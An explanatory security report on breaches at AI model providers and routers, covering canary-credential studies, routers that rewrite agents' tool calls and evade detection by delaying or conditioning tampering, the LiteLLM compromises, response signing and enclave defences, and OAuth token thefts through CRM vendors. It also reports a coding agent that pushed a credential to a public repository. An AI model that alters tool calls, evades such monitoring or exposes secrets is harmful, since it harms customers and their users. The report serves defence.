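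Several of the early notices understated the damage. At first Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had accessed datasets, but a month later it did. Notion first heard that the attackers had taken only test data. Cursor's notice of October 29 named one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313, and said it had no evidence that others were affected, but the later update added version 2.1.312. Investigators find things gradually, so these revisions don't imply dishonesty. A company whose provider calls an incident minor should probably replace its credentials anyway, because doing so takes little effort and the final report could take a month.

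### Together AI's leaked credential

TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that Together AI's own coding agent pushed a credential to a public code repository. An outsider found the credential and used it to download samples of prompts from June and July 2026 that customers had sent to three open models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The outsider then tested whether secrets in the prompts worked.

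Developers have been publishing keys by accident since before language models existed, and thieves run programs that search public repositories for them. A coding agent can make the same mistake, perhaps more often if it commits code without anyone reading it first. An intruder who finds a key this way needs no particular skill and doesn't have to break into anything.

Engineers have good reason to test software with real prompts, as Together AI did, because invented prompts rarely include the odd formatting and long conversations that cause failures. But a provider's schedule for deleting ordinary logs may not cover prompts kept for testing.

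### The Dragos canary study

Fireworks and Together AI announced their own breaches and may have discovered them themselves. In a study at Dragos, Moore looked for thefts that nobody had announced.

When somebody uses a planted credential, the researcher gets an alert and can check their records for which provider received the credential, for which model and when. Nobody could plausibly guess the credential, so whoever used it must have read the prompt containing it or a copy of that prompt.

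A single alert doesn't show who leaked the prompt. It could have been the provider, a supplier that stores the provider's logs, or an API router that the prompt passed through. Repeated alerts help identify the source. If a router were leaking, keys sent through it to many providers should trigger alerts. If every alert comes from keys sent to one provider, the likely source is that provider or one of its suppliers. The method can't distinguish an outside intruder from a dishonest employee.

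An alert could go off without any theft, because some companies scan text for exposed credentials and test whether they work so they can warn the owner. But that wouldn't explain why the people who used Moore's planted keys went on to search for more secrets.

The method misses any thief who copies prompts without trying the credentials in them. If a thief copies *n* planted prompts and tries each credential with probability *p*, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming that each decision is independent. For a thief who tries one credential in a thousand, that chance is over 99% with 5,000 planted prompts but only about 10% with 100. The study therefore needed about two million prompts, and it could still have missed a small theft.

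A thief could also recognize the bait and avoid it, or keep the keys and try them after the study ended. Someone who wanted trade secrets or personal details would have no reason to use an Amazon key. So the three breaches Moore reported are a minimum. They also don't give an industry-wide rate, because providers differ in how many planted prompts they received and in what their intruders were looking for.

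OpenRouter responded by removing three providers from its service. It also withdrew the zero data retention status of 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). Customers can use this status to decide where to send sensitive requests, and some of the leaked prompts had been sent under it. An endpoint that lost the status didn't necessarily leak anything. But OpenRouter had been passing on a promise it couldn't verify, and customers relied on it as if someone had checked.

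The three providers that OpenRouter removed were fewer than 5% of its total, but a router can send one company's requests to many providers. If the retailer let a router choose the cheapest available provider for each request, its customers' conversations might pass through a dozen companies in a month, and a leak at any one of them would expose some of those conversations.

### Breaches at fourth parties

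The October 24 intrusion at Fireworks began at a cloud company that most Fireworks customers had probably never heard of. OpenAI had a similar but milder incident in November 2025 through Mixpanel, an analytics company that recorded how people used OpenAI's website for API customers.

Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025, that an attacker had broken into part of its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25, and OpenAI published a notice the next day. The data included names and email addresses on API accounts, approximate locations, browser details, and user and organization IDs. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that the attacker got no prompts, responses, API keys, passwords or payment details.

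If the retailer had been an OpenAI customer, that file would not have contained its shoppers' records, but it could have contained its developers' names and email addresses and the identifier of its account. An attacker could use those details to write a convincing fake email asking a developer to log in and replace an API key. OpenAI warned customers about such messages. A developer who fell for one could hand over the key that the agent uses. The attacker would then have used data stolen from an analytics company to get into the retailer's model account, without breaking into OpenAI.

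Mixpanel had contact details and browsing data, while the cloud company ran machines from which an attacker could reach customer datasets. A list of a provider's suppliers is therefore of limited use unless it also shows what each one stores or can reach. Even then, the retailer would hear about a breach at one of those suppliers only after the provider did.

### Smaller hosts and the largest laboratories

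The breached providers in these cases mostly hosted open models, as did NEAR AI. Such companies are younger and have fewer staff than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though not all are small, given Fireworks' valuation. Some of them also train models for customers, which gives an intruder more to steal because training requires the customers' datasets and often the keys to their storage, while answering requests requires neither.

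The attackers mostly used ordinary methods. They got in with stolen credentials, a publicly exposed key, or access to a supplier's machines, none of which required tricking a language model. The cases are therefore fairly strong evidence that customers should vet a small host as they would any other young cloud company, and shouldn't assume that AI expertise implies security expertise. They are weaker evidence that small hosts are less secure than large ones, because nobody has published comparable figures for both.

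The cases also offer little evidence of tampering with models. Fireworks reported access to unfinished models, which is theft of a customer's work, but it hasn't reported that anyone changed them. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing open models, had an intrusion in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site).

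Little is publicly known about breaches at the largest laboratories. None of the incidents described here was a theft of customers' prompts from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the Mixpanel case exposed only account details. These companies can afford larger security teams and have strong commercial reasons to protect their models. They are also the most attractive targets because they hold far more customer conversations, some of which would interest government spies. Such spies are the intruders a large laboratory has most reason to fear, and canaries would be least useful against them, because a spy who copied prompts for their content would not use the planted keys.

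On this evidence alone, a large laboratory would probably be the safer provider for the retailer's customer conversations, but the size of the advantage is unknown. The choice matters less if the retailer then gives a smaller company a copy of the same conversations for training or analysis, as Notion and Cursor did.

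## Can a customer tell whether a model's response was altered?

A customer usually can't tell. A retailer that connects directly to its LLM provider can be sure that a response came from the provider's server, because TLS authenticates that server, but it can't see whether the response was altered inside the provider. If the retailer connects through a router, it can be sure only that the response came from the router.

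### Why a substitute looks genuine

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the response-path integrity gap. The paper splits a response into *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is text for people to read and *c* contains the tool calls. The agent's software checks the format of *c* but not who produced it, so it runs substituted tool calls if they are correctly formatted.

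A request may also pass through more than one router. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes an example from the study by Liu and colleagues. A developer buys access from a reseller, who buys from an aggregator, who uses OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but each of the four can read and change the traffic.

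Agent software doesn't make up for this. Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None checked whether a response had been altered, and at least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a valid format, though a permission prompt might still have stopped some of them after they arrived. Fu and colleagues tested four coding agents with 400 malicious samples and measured what the agents did. Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks.

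Altered responses can also produce results that look normal. Luo and colleagues used a router to weaken the security of model-written code. On a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness, because the tests checked whether the code worked but not whether it was secure. The retailer has a similar problem if it judges its agent by whether cases get closed and customers get polite replies.

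Some providers already sign parts of their responses so that they can check them when the customer sends them back in the next request. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the blocks that contain a model's reasoning, and Google attaches signatures to reasoning and tool calls. By the time the provider checks these signatures, the retailer's software has already paid the refund. A router also handles that next request, so it could presumably restore the original tool call before the provider checks it. OpenAI can enforce the format of a tool call, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs, but neither signs individual calls.

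### The study of 428 API routers

Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of malicious routers in April 2026. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

Researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on an isolated test machine. The agent carried out every tool call it received while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also sent canary credentials through the routers.

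| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Luo and colleagues cite 17 routers that abused credentials. Fu and colleagues cite 18, probably because they added the Ethereum case, a loss of under $50, to the 17 AWS cases.

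The two routers that hid their behaviour matter most to anyone testing a supplier. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only when the agent was running without human approval on a project in one of two programming languages. A customer who tried 20 requests before signing up would have caught neither. The researchers could have missed other routers for the same reason, so the true number may be higher than nine.

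A bad result doesn't prove that the router's operator was dishonest, because another company further along the chain could be at fault. Two decoy studies showed how easily that can happen. In the first, researchers leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens through it, and the researchers could see more than seven coding sessions in plain text. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had reused the key.

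In the second, they set up poorly secured relay servers on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Traffic soon began to arrive from users who had presumably never heard of these servers. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so whoever ran the relay could have run commands on the user's machine.

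The study gives little evidence of how often corporate suppliers tamper with responses. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language markets, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. The researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. Even for paid routers of the kind they sampled, one in 28 is a weak basis for estimating a rate. If the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%.

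It does show that some people sell or give away altered responses, and that ordinary agents act on them. A company with a registered office, a contract and large customers has much more to lose by cheating than an anonymous seller. But an attacker who breaks into such a company gets the same power over tool calls without having to protect its reputation.

### How LiteLLM became hostile twice

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of the open-source router LiteLLM through its normal distribution channels.

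LiteLLM traced the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner its developers used in their build process. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of both incidents, the attackers used a stolen token to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first version appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes.

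The October attack began with a mistake in May, when LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, says this led to the theft of three tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious change and to approve it, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. Requiring a second person to approve each change gives little protection when the attacker holds both people's credentials.

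| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Token stolen through a security scanner | Master key exposed in May and never revoked |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | About 47,000 by one count | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Affected for about two and a half hours |

The March total is uncertain. Crosley gives 47,000 installs, while G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the packages. The October figure comes from the security company Wiz. Neither figure shows how many companies were affected, because some downloads were repeats.

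The October version stole credentials and installed a backdoor. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) adds that it copied the LLM provider keys from the router's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could reach, a sign of LLMjacking. As of late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through this version.

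If the retailer had run LiteLLM and set its servers to fetch the latest image at each restart, a restart on October 21 while the malicious version was available would have installed it. Specifying an exact earlier version would have prevented this. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because LiteLLM says its own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The company had tightened its release process after the March attack, but that didn't prevent the second one.

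Public descriptions of both attacks concern stolen credentials, though malicious code inside a router could also have altered tool calls.

Even a router with an honest operator can expose its users through a bug. One flaw in LiteLLM let anyone with a valid user key make the router send its provider keys to an address they chose. The developers released fixes in August 2026. Crosley advises companies that gave user keys to people they don't fully trust to replace their provider keys as well as install the update.

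### What the customer can do alone

Liu and colleagues used artificial data they had generated to test three defences that need no help from the router or the provider. The results therefore show how the defences compare, but not how well they would work for the retailer.

A policy gate blocks every action that isn't on an approved list. The study's gate blocked commands that fetched files from unlisted websites or installed unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But when the researchers assumed an attacker who knew the rules and used approved sources, the gate failed every time. Fu and colleagues also found that approved lists only partly reduced the risk.

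The retailer's $200 refund limit has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the limit can ask for exactly $200. Such rules are still worth having because they cap the damage even if nobody detects the attack. The retailer can also make them much stricter for a customer service agent than a developer can for a coding agent.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks. It detected 89% of plain injections, but only about half of those in which the router substituted a software package or waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. If 200 customers a day wrote to the retailer and each case led to two actions, staff would have to review about 27 false alarms a day. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, detection of plain injections fell to 43.5%, and it caught almost none of the substituted packages.

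Screening works poorly because an altered call can look normal. Luo and colleagues tried several detectors on altered code, and the best caught 30% in one test and 9% in another. They also tried four defences designed for prompt injection. These reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to between 46% and 53%, after the attacker had adapted to one of them. The agents also completed fewer of their normal tasks. A $200 refund for a cracked appliance is ordinary for a shop, so a detector that looks only at the refund could not tell that the model had specified $45.

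The third defence is an append-only log, a record that the software can add to but nobody can later change. Each entry contains the request, the response and a hash of the response (a short code that changes if the response does). The log in the study needed about 1.26 KB per entry. At that size, the retailer's 600 requests a day would take up less than 300 MB a year, so the cost of storage is no reason to go without a log.

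A log records only what the router delivered, and it doesn't stop an attack. The retailer would need the provider's copy to prove that the router had changed something, and a provider that keeps no data wouldn't have one. The log is more useful after an announcement like LiteLLM's, when the retailer needs to know which cases went through the router that day. The bill may also offer a clue, because a router that asks the model to rewrite the text around an altered call to match its style roughly doubles the tokens used for that turn.

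### Signatures by the provider

Liu and colleagues conclude that no defence on the customer's side can prove that a router delivered the original response. They propose that the provider sign each response so that the customer can detect changes, much as mail servers sign emails using a system called DKIM.

Luo and colleagues built a version called sign-c. It has a gateway at the provider, which holds a secret signing key, and a small program next to the agent, which checks the signatures. For each response, the gateway signs

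*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request, *c* contains the tool calls, and *H* is a hash function. The function *κ* reduces the tool calls to a standard form that contains their order, identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The standard form is necessary because honest routers often change the spacing or the order of fields, which would invalidate a signature over the raw text.

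Suppose the model's response calls for a $45 refund and the router changes it to $200. The retailer's program computes the hash of the $200 call, finds that it doesn't match the signed hash and rejects the call. The router can't make a new signature without the key. It can't reuse an old signed refund either, because the session and turn would be wrong. If it removes the signature, the program rejects the response, since the retailer has recorded in advance that this provider always signs. The router can still block responses entirely, but the retailer would notice.

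In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine one. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that took nearly 18 seconds. However, the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves and did not test every way honest routers reformat a response. A provider could sign responses itself with little overhead, so the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt it.

The signature doesn't cover ordinary text. The model's reply to the customer in the example deployment is text, so a router could still add a false instruction to it, such as a request to confirm card details on another website. Signatures also don't stop a router from reading the traffic, but Sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message until it reaches the provider's gateway.

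Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that covers the whole response, including the text. It also handles streaming, in which the provider sends a response in small pieces as the model writes it. The provider gives each piece a hash *H*ᵢ that includes its position and combines it with everything before it:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two values. If a router adds, removes or reorders a piece of the response, the final value changes and the signature check fails. A router that changes a response for a legitimate reason, such as removing personal details, can sign a receipt for the change. The customer then decides which routers' receipts to accept. Guan tested the design only on a local prototype.

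### Attested routers

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or change the traffic. AEGIS needs nothing from the provider. The part of the router that handles plain text runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The retailer checks the enclave through attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of exactly which program is running.

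1. The operator publishes the source code of the enclave program and enters a record of it in a public log.
2. The retailer reviews the code, builds the program itself and notes its measurement, a hash of the finished program.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the retailer's server asks the enclave for its attestation. It checks the measurement and makes sure that the evidence is fresh and belongs to this connection.
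4. If any check fails, it sends nothing. If they all pass, it sends the request in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider whose address is fixed in the program, and returns the response unchanged.

The rest of the router, which handles accounts and billing, stays outside the enclave and receives only usage figures. This keeps the trusted part down to 851 lines of code, short enough for a customer to review. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

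All four kinds of attack from the study of malicious routers worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The researchers also captured a live response as it crossed the operator's machine and found only encrypted data. They sent 100 requests to each of three real providers, and all 300 requests succeeded.

The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds. The same program took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the protection added about 2 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request, but a typical customer complaint is far shorter than that. Since the model calls took about a second, the retailer's customers wouldn't notice the difference.

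The operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, and researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns. The design also depends on the enclave hardware, which researchers have broken before, and on somebody reviewing the code properly. A retailer that doesn't want to review each new version can accept any that carries a signature it already trusts. But it would then be exposed to the same problem as on October 21, when LiteLLM's genuine release process signed malicious code.

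### If the provider is compromised

AEGIS and provider signatures both depend on an honest provider. Xie and colleagues state this assumption, and Luo and colleagues exclude providers that tamper with their own models. If an attacker inside the provider changes a refund from $45 to $200 before the response reaches the signing gateway, the gateway signs the $200 refund and AEGIS then delivers it unchanged.

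Signatures might still help against some attackers. If the provider signed each response on the machine that ran the model, an attacker who controlled only the web gateway in front of it couldn't alter tool calls unnoticed. But an attacker who controlled the model server could get false responses signed.

Attested inference is designed so that customers don't have to trust the provider's staff or most of its systems. The provider runs the model inside protected hardware, and the customer checks the attestation before sending a prompt. Xie and colleagues describe some services that tie this check to published programs and a public log, and others that let customers rebuild the software and compare measurements. If the retailer's encrypted connection ended inside the protected area, an intruder elsewhere at the provider could not read the kettle case or change the refund.

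The retailer would have to use a model that such a service hosts, so it couldn't protect a closed model this way unless the model's developer offered attestation. It would also have to trust far more code than with AEGIS, because the protected area has to contain all the software that runs the model. Attestation identifies that software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, as the November breach at NEAR AI demonstrated. The provider also has physical access to the hardware, which makes some attacks on the enclave easier for an insider.

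A customer can also test whether an API serves the model it advertises. Fingerprinting checks the responses for features typical of a particular model. Model Equality Testing, a method from 2025, compares a set of responses from the API with a set from a reference copy to test whether both could have come from the same model. In other schemes, such as SVIP, the provider returns evidence from inside the model along with each response.

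These tests can catch a seller who substitutes a cheaper model. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. Of the endpoints they checked, 45.83% failed a fingerprint test. They also found services that seemed to run the right model but behaved differently from the official version, perhaps because of different settings or hidden instructions.

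Statistical tests are much weaker against an attacker who changes only a few responses. Luo and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to runs in which a router had altered the tool calls and had the same model rewrite the surrounding text. The test flagged only 54.2% of these runs. A careful attacker would also alter far fewer responses than the researchers did. If an attacker changes one response in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing an altered response, and a single one wouldn't shift the statistics. If the attacker changes only responses about real refunds, the retailer's test questions would never get an altered response.

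## How have attackers reached CRM data through connected vendors?

In 2025 and 2026, attackers repeatedly obtained OAuth tokens issued to connected vendors and used them to copy records from those vendors' customers. The largest of these thefts began at Salesloft, a sales software company whose Drift product puts a chat window on other companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce.

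### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, describes the break-in. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes what the attacker did with the stolen tokens.

1. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept code. They downloaded files from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.
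2. During the same months, they explored the systems that run Salesloft's main product and Drift. Investigators found only limited exploration on the Salesloft side.
3. They then got into Drift's environment on AWS and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.
4. From August 8 to at least August 18, they used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts and export large amounts of data.
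5. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, dates the attacker's first activity to March 22, about four and a half months before the first known queries of customer data. Until then, Drift's customers had little chance of noticing the attack because all the activity was at their supplier.

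In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or Drift's AWS environment. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user without a password. The attacker also copied code and environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts and often include keys. The attacker probably used a key found this way to get into the AWS environment, but the summary doesn't confirm this or explain how the attacker got the GitHub tokens.

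The number of victims is uncertain, and the evidence probably supports no estimate more precise than "hundreds". Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), posted on August 26, refers to "a small number of customers". The figure usually quoted is over 700 organizations potentially affected. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives up to 700 victims, but for a year-long campaign that included other methods and vendors.

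On August 9, the attacker went beyond Salesforce and used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues reported this on August 28 and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected Drift to another product with an API key had to revoke that key themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

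### Why multifactor login didn't help

Drift's customers had completed any second login step when they approved the product, perhaps years earlier. The attacker therefore never had to log in, and even hardware keys would not have helped.

SC Media describes an earlier method that also got past this protection. The criminal group ShinyHunters tricked Salesforce users into approving a malicious version of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in and out of Salesforce. This approval gave the group access even if the employee had passed every login check.

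### Why the thieves searched support cases

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce account, then exported records and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. The identifiers of long-term AWS keys start with AKIA, so a plain text search can find them even in millions of words.

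Support cases, like prompts, often contain secrets. A customer may paste in a log file without noticing that it contains an access key, or an engineer may note a temporary password for a colleague. Even a customer that guards its AWS account may therefore have a working key to it in a supplier's CRM. An attacker who started by compromising Salesloft could use such a key to get into the systems of a company that had never used Drift but had opened a support case with one of Drift's customers.

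The example retailer's cases would be less useful to this kind of thief, since few shoppers include cloud keys in their complaints. But the cases would contain names, addresses and details of real orders, which would make a fake refund email convincing. Staff comments might also occasionally include a login for a courier's website.

### What happened at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure and security company, published an unusually detailed account of its losses. Visitors to its website could contact the company through Drift, and it handled customer support in Salesforce.

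The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on August 12 and listed the types of records in it. Over the next two days they counted accounts, contacts and users, and studied how support staff handled cases. They also looked up the limits on automated requests, which Cloudflare believes helped them avoid detection. They were then inactive for almost 48 hours.

The attackers returned on August 16 to count the cases. The next day, they logged in from a different address and started a bulk export at 11:11:56, which finished at 11:15:18. Within another 24 seconds, they deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

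The export contained the subject and text of support cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens that customers or staff had included. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Cloudflare says it never asks customers to put credentials in a support case.

Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens three days after the export, too late to prevent the theft of Cloudflare's data. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23, and Cloudflare notified its affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the theft.

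The attacker had been in the account for almost five days before the export, which was long enough for someone to stop them. Salesloft lists the internet addresses that Drift uses and says customers should treat any use of a Drift token from another address as suspect. An alert based on that list could have gone off at the first login. But a customer has to know that the list exists and collect the right logs, and Cloudflare notes that records of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture. The retailer would probably miss the intrusion too, since a security company did.

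### Gainsight's old tokens

Gainsight's software helps companies keep their customers, and it connects to Salesforce. On November 19, 2025, Salesforce saw requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's systems or internet addresses. It revoked all the integration's tokens the same day. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google's researchers linked the activity to ShinyHunters.

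A day later, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, says customers' administrators created the oldest in October 2017 and the newest in August 2023. The attacker tested about 250 of them on October 22 to see which still worked, then used the working ones from November 16 to 19.

Nobody has established where the tokens came from. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* reports no evidence of an active attacker in Gainsight's logs. But those logs go back only one year and the newest token was more than two years old, so they couldn't have recorded a theft in 2023. The tokens could have leaked from Gainsight or from computers outside its control. Gainsight chose to act as if they had leaked from its own systems.

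Only about 23% of the tokens were still in Gainsight's systems in late November, because customers had replaced the rest over the years. This is good evidence that the attacker had an old copy of them and hadn't just broken in. The figure doesn't show how many tokens still worked at Salesforce, since an old token works until someone revokes it there.

The extent of the theft is also unclear. Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight App Tokens After Suspected OAuth Abuse* cites Google as saying more than 200 Salesforce accounts were potentially affected. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that the unauthorized access lasted from October 23 to November 19, longer than the four days of heavy use that Parameswaran describes. A customer checking its logs should cover the longer period.

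The case shows that a forgotten approval can remain a risk for years. If the retailer had tried a mailing tool in 2019 and cancelled its subscription after a month, the tool's token might still give access to the CRM today, because cancelling a subscription doesn't necessarily revoke the token.

### Klue's planted code

Klue sells sales teams research on their competitors. On June 11, 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other systems. The code collected OAuth access and refresh tokens, including those for Salesforce. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that Salesforce warned Klue on June 12 and Klue disabled the affected service and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026)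 says that Salesforce disabled the integration on June 17.

The one-day figure counts only from the attacker's last step. CrowdStrike describes the GitHub token as "previously compromised" and couldn't tell how the attacker obtained it, so it may have been stolen long before. Earlier reports described an old credential left over from an abandoned prototype.

The attacker still had time to copy a lot of data. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) says more than a dozen organizations confirmed they were affected. Many of them, including LastPass, BeyondTrust, Tanium and Huntress, sell security products. The stolen tokens also covered HubSpot, Slack, Google Drive and several other services, though the thefts FINRA describes were from Salesforce.

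Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales staff's notes, but no passwords or payment card data. Its employees began receiving extortion emails on June 16. The head of a company that uses Huntress told Millward that the thieves seemed to have taken "a whole bunch of normal CRM data" of fairly low importance. That may be right for Huntress, but FINRA also lists support cases among the stolen data, and at Cloudflare the credentials were in the support cases.

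FINRA names a new extortion group called Icarus as the attacker, while SC Media attributes the theft to ShinyHunters. The retailer would need the same defences against either group.

### Vercel and Context.ai

The same method works outside a CRM. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, had a breach in April 2026 that began at Context.ai, a small AI company. Context.ai had offered AI Office Suite, whose agents made documents and presentations. The agents could also act in a user's other applications, but they needed OAuth tokens to do so.

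Trend Micro (2026) traces the break-in to a Lumma Stealer infection at Context.ai in about February. Lumma Stealer is malware that steals credentials. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired CrowdStrike, notified one customer it believed was affected, and shut the environment down. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned only in April, from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well. Shutting down the environment did not revoke any stolen tokens.

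One of those tokens belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and then reached the company's internal systems. The attacker read environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, some of which contained API keys and database passwords. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects wouldn't be enough, because stolen keys would still work on the services that issued them.

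Vercel says the incident affected a limited subset of its customers, and it later found a small number of additional accounts. It declared the incident closed on October 16.

Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but one Vercel employee had tried a Context.ai consumer product. Context.ai says Vercel's settings allowed that employee to grant broad access to company data. A review of Vercel's official suppliers would probably have missed Context.ai, so a list of every application with a token for the company's Google accounts would have been more useful.

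### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Stolen from the vendor | What it opened | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens from Drift's AWS environment | Salesforce records at hundreds of companies; a few Google email accounts | Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens |
| Gainsight, November 2025 | 285 old OAuth tokens, possibly taken from somewhere else | Salesforce records, potentially in more than 200 accounts | Salesforce | Salesforce revoked the integration's tokens |
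| Klue, June 2026 | OAuth tokens, collected by planted code | Salesforce records at more than a dozen companies | Salesforce | Klue disabled the service and replaced the credentials |
| Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026 | Users' OAuth tokens | One employee's Google account, then Vercel's systems and customers' keys | Context.ai noticed the break-in; Vercel identified the misuse of a token | Vercel's own clean-up, after Context.ai's shutdown had failed to stop it |

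Salesforce noticed all three CRM thefts before the vendor did, as far as the published accounts show. It is best placed to notice because it can see the same unfamiliar address using Drift's tokens at many companies, while each customer sees only a single odd connection from Drift. A retailer with a smaller CRM supplier shouldn't assume that the supplier watches as closely.

Detection also seems to have become faster, though three incidents are too few to establish a trend. At Drift, revocation came 12 days after the first known queries. At Gainsight, it came three days after heavy use began, but 28 days after the attacker's first tests. At Klue, it took one day. The attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes, so faster detection reduces the number of victims more than it helps any particular one.

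### The platform and its integrations

In the three CRM cases, attackers abused the integrations and didn't break into the core Salesforce platform. They used tokens that Salesforce had issued to export data through interfaces built for that purpose, so they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's code or access to its servers.

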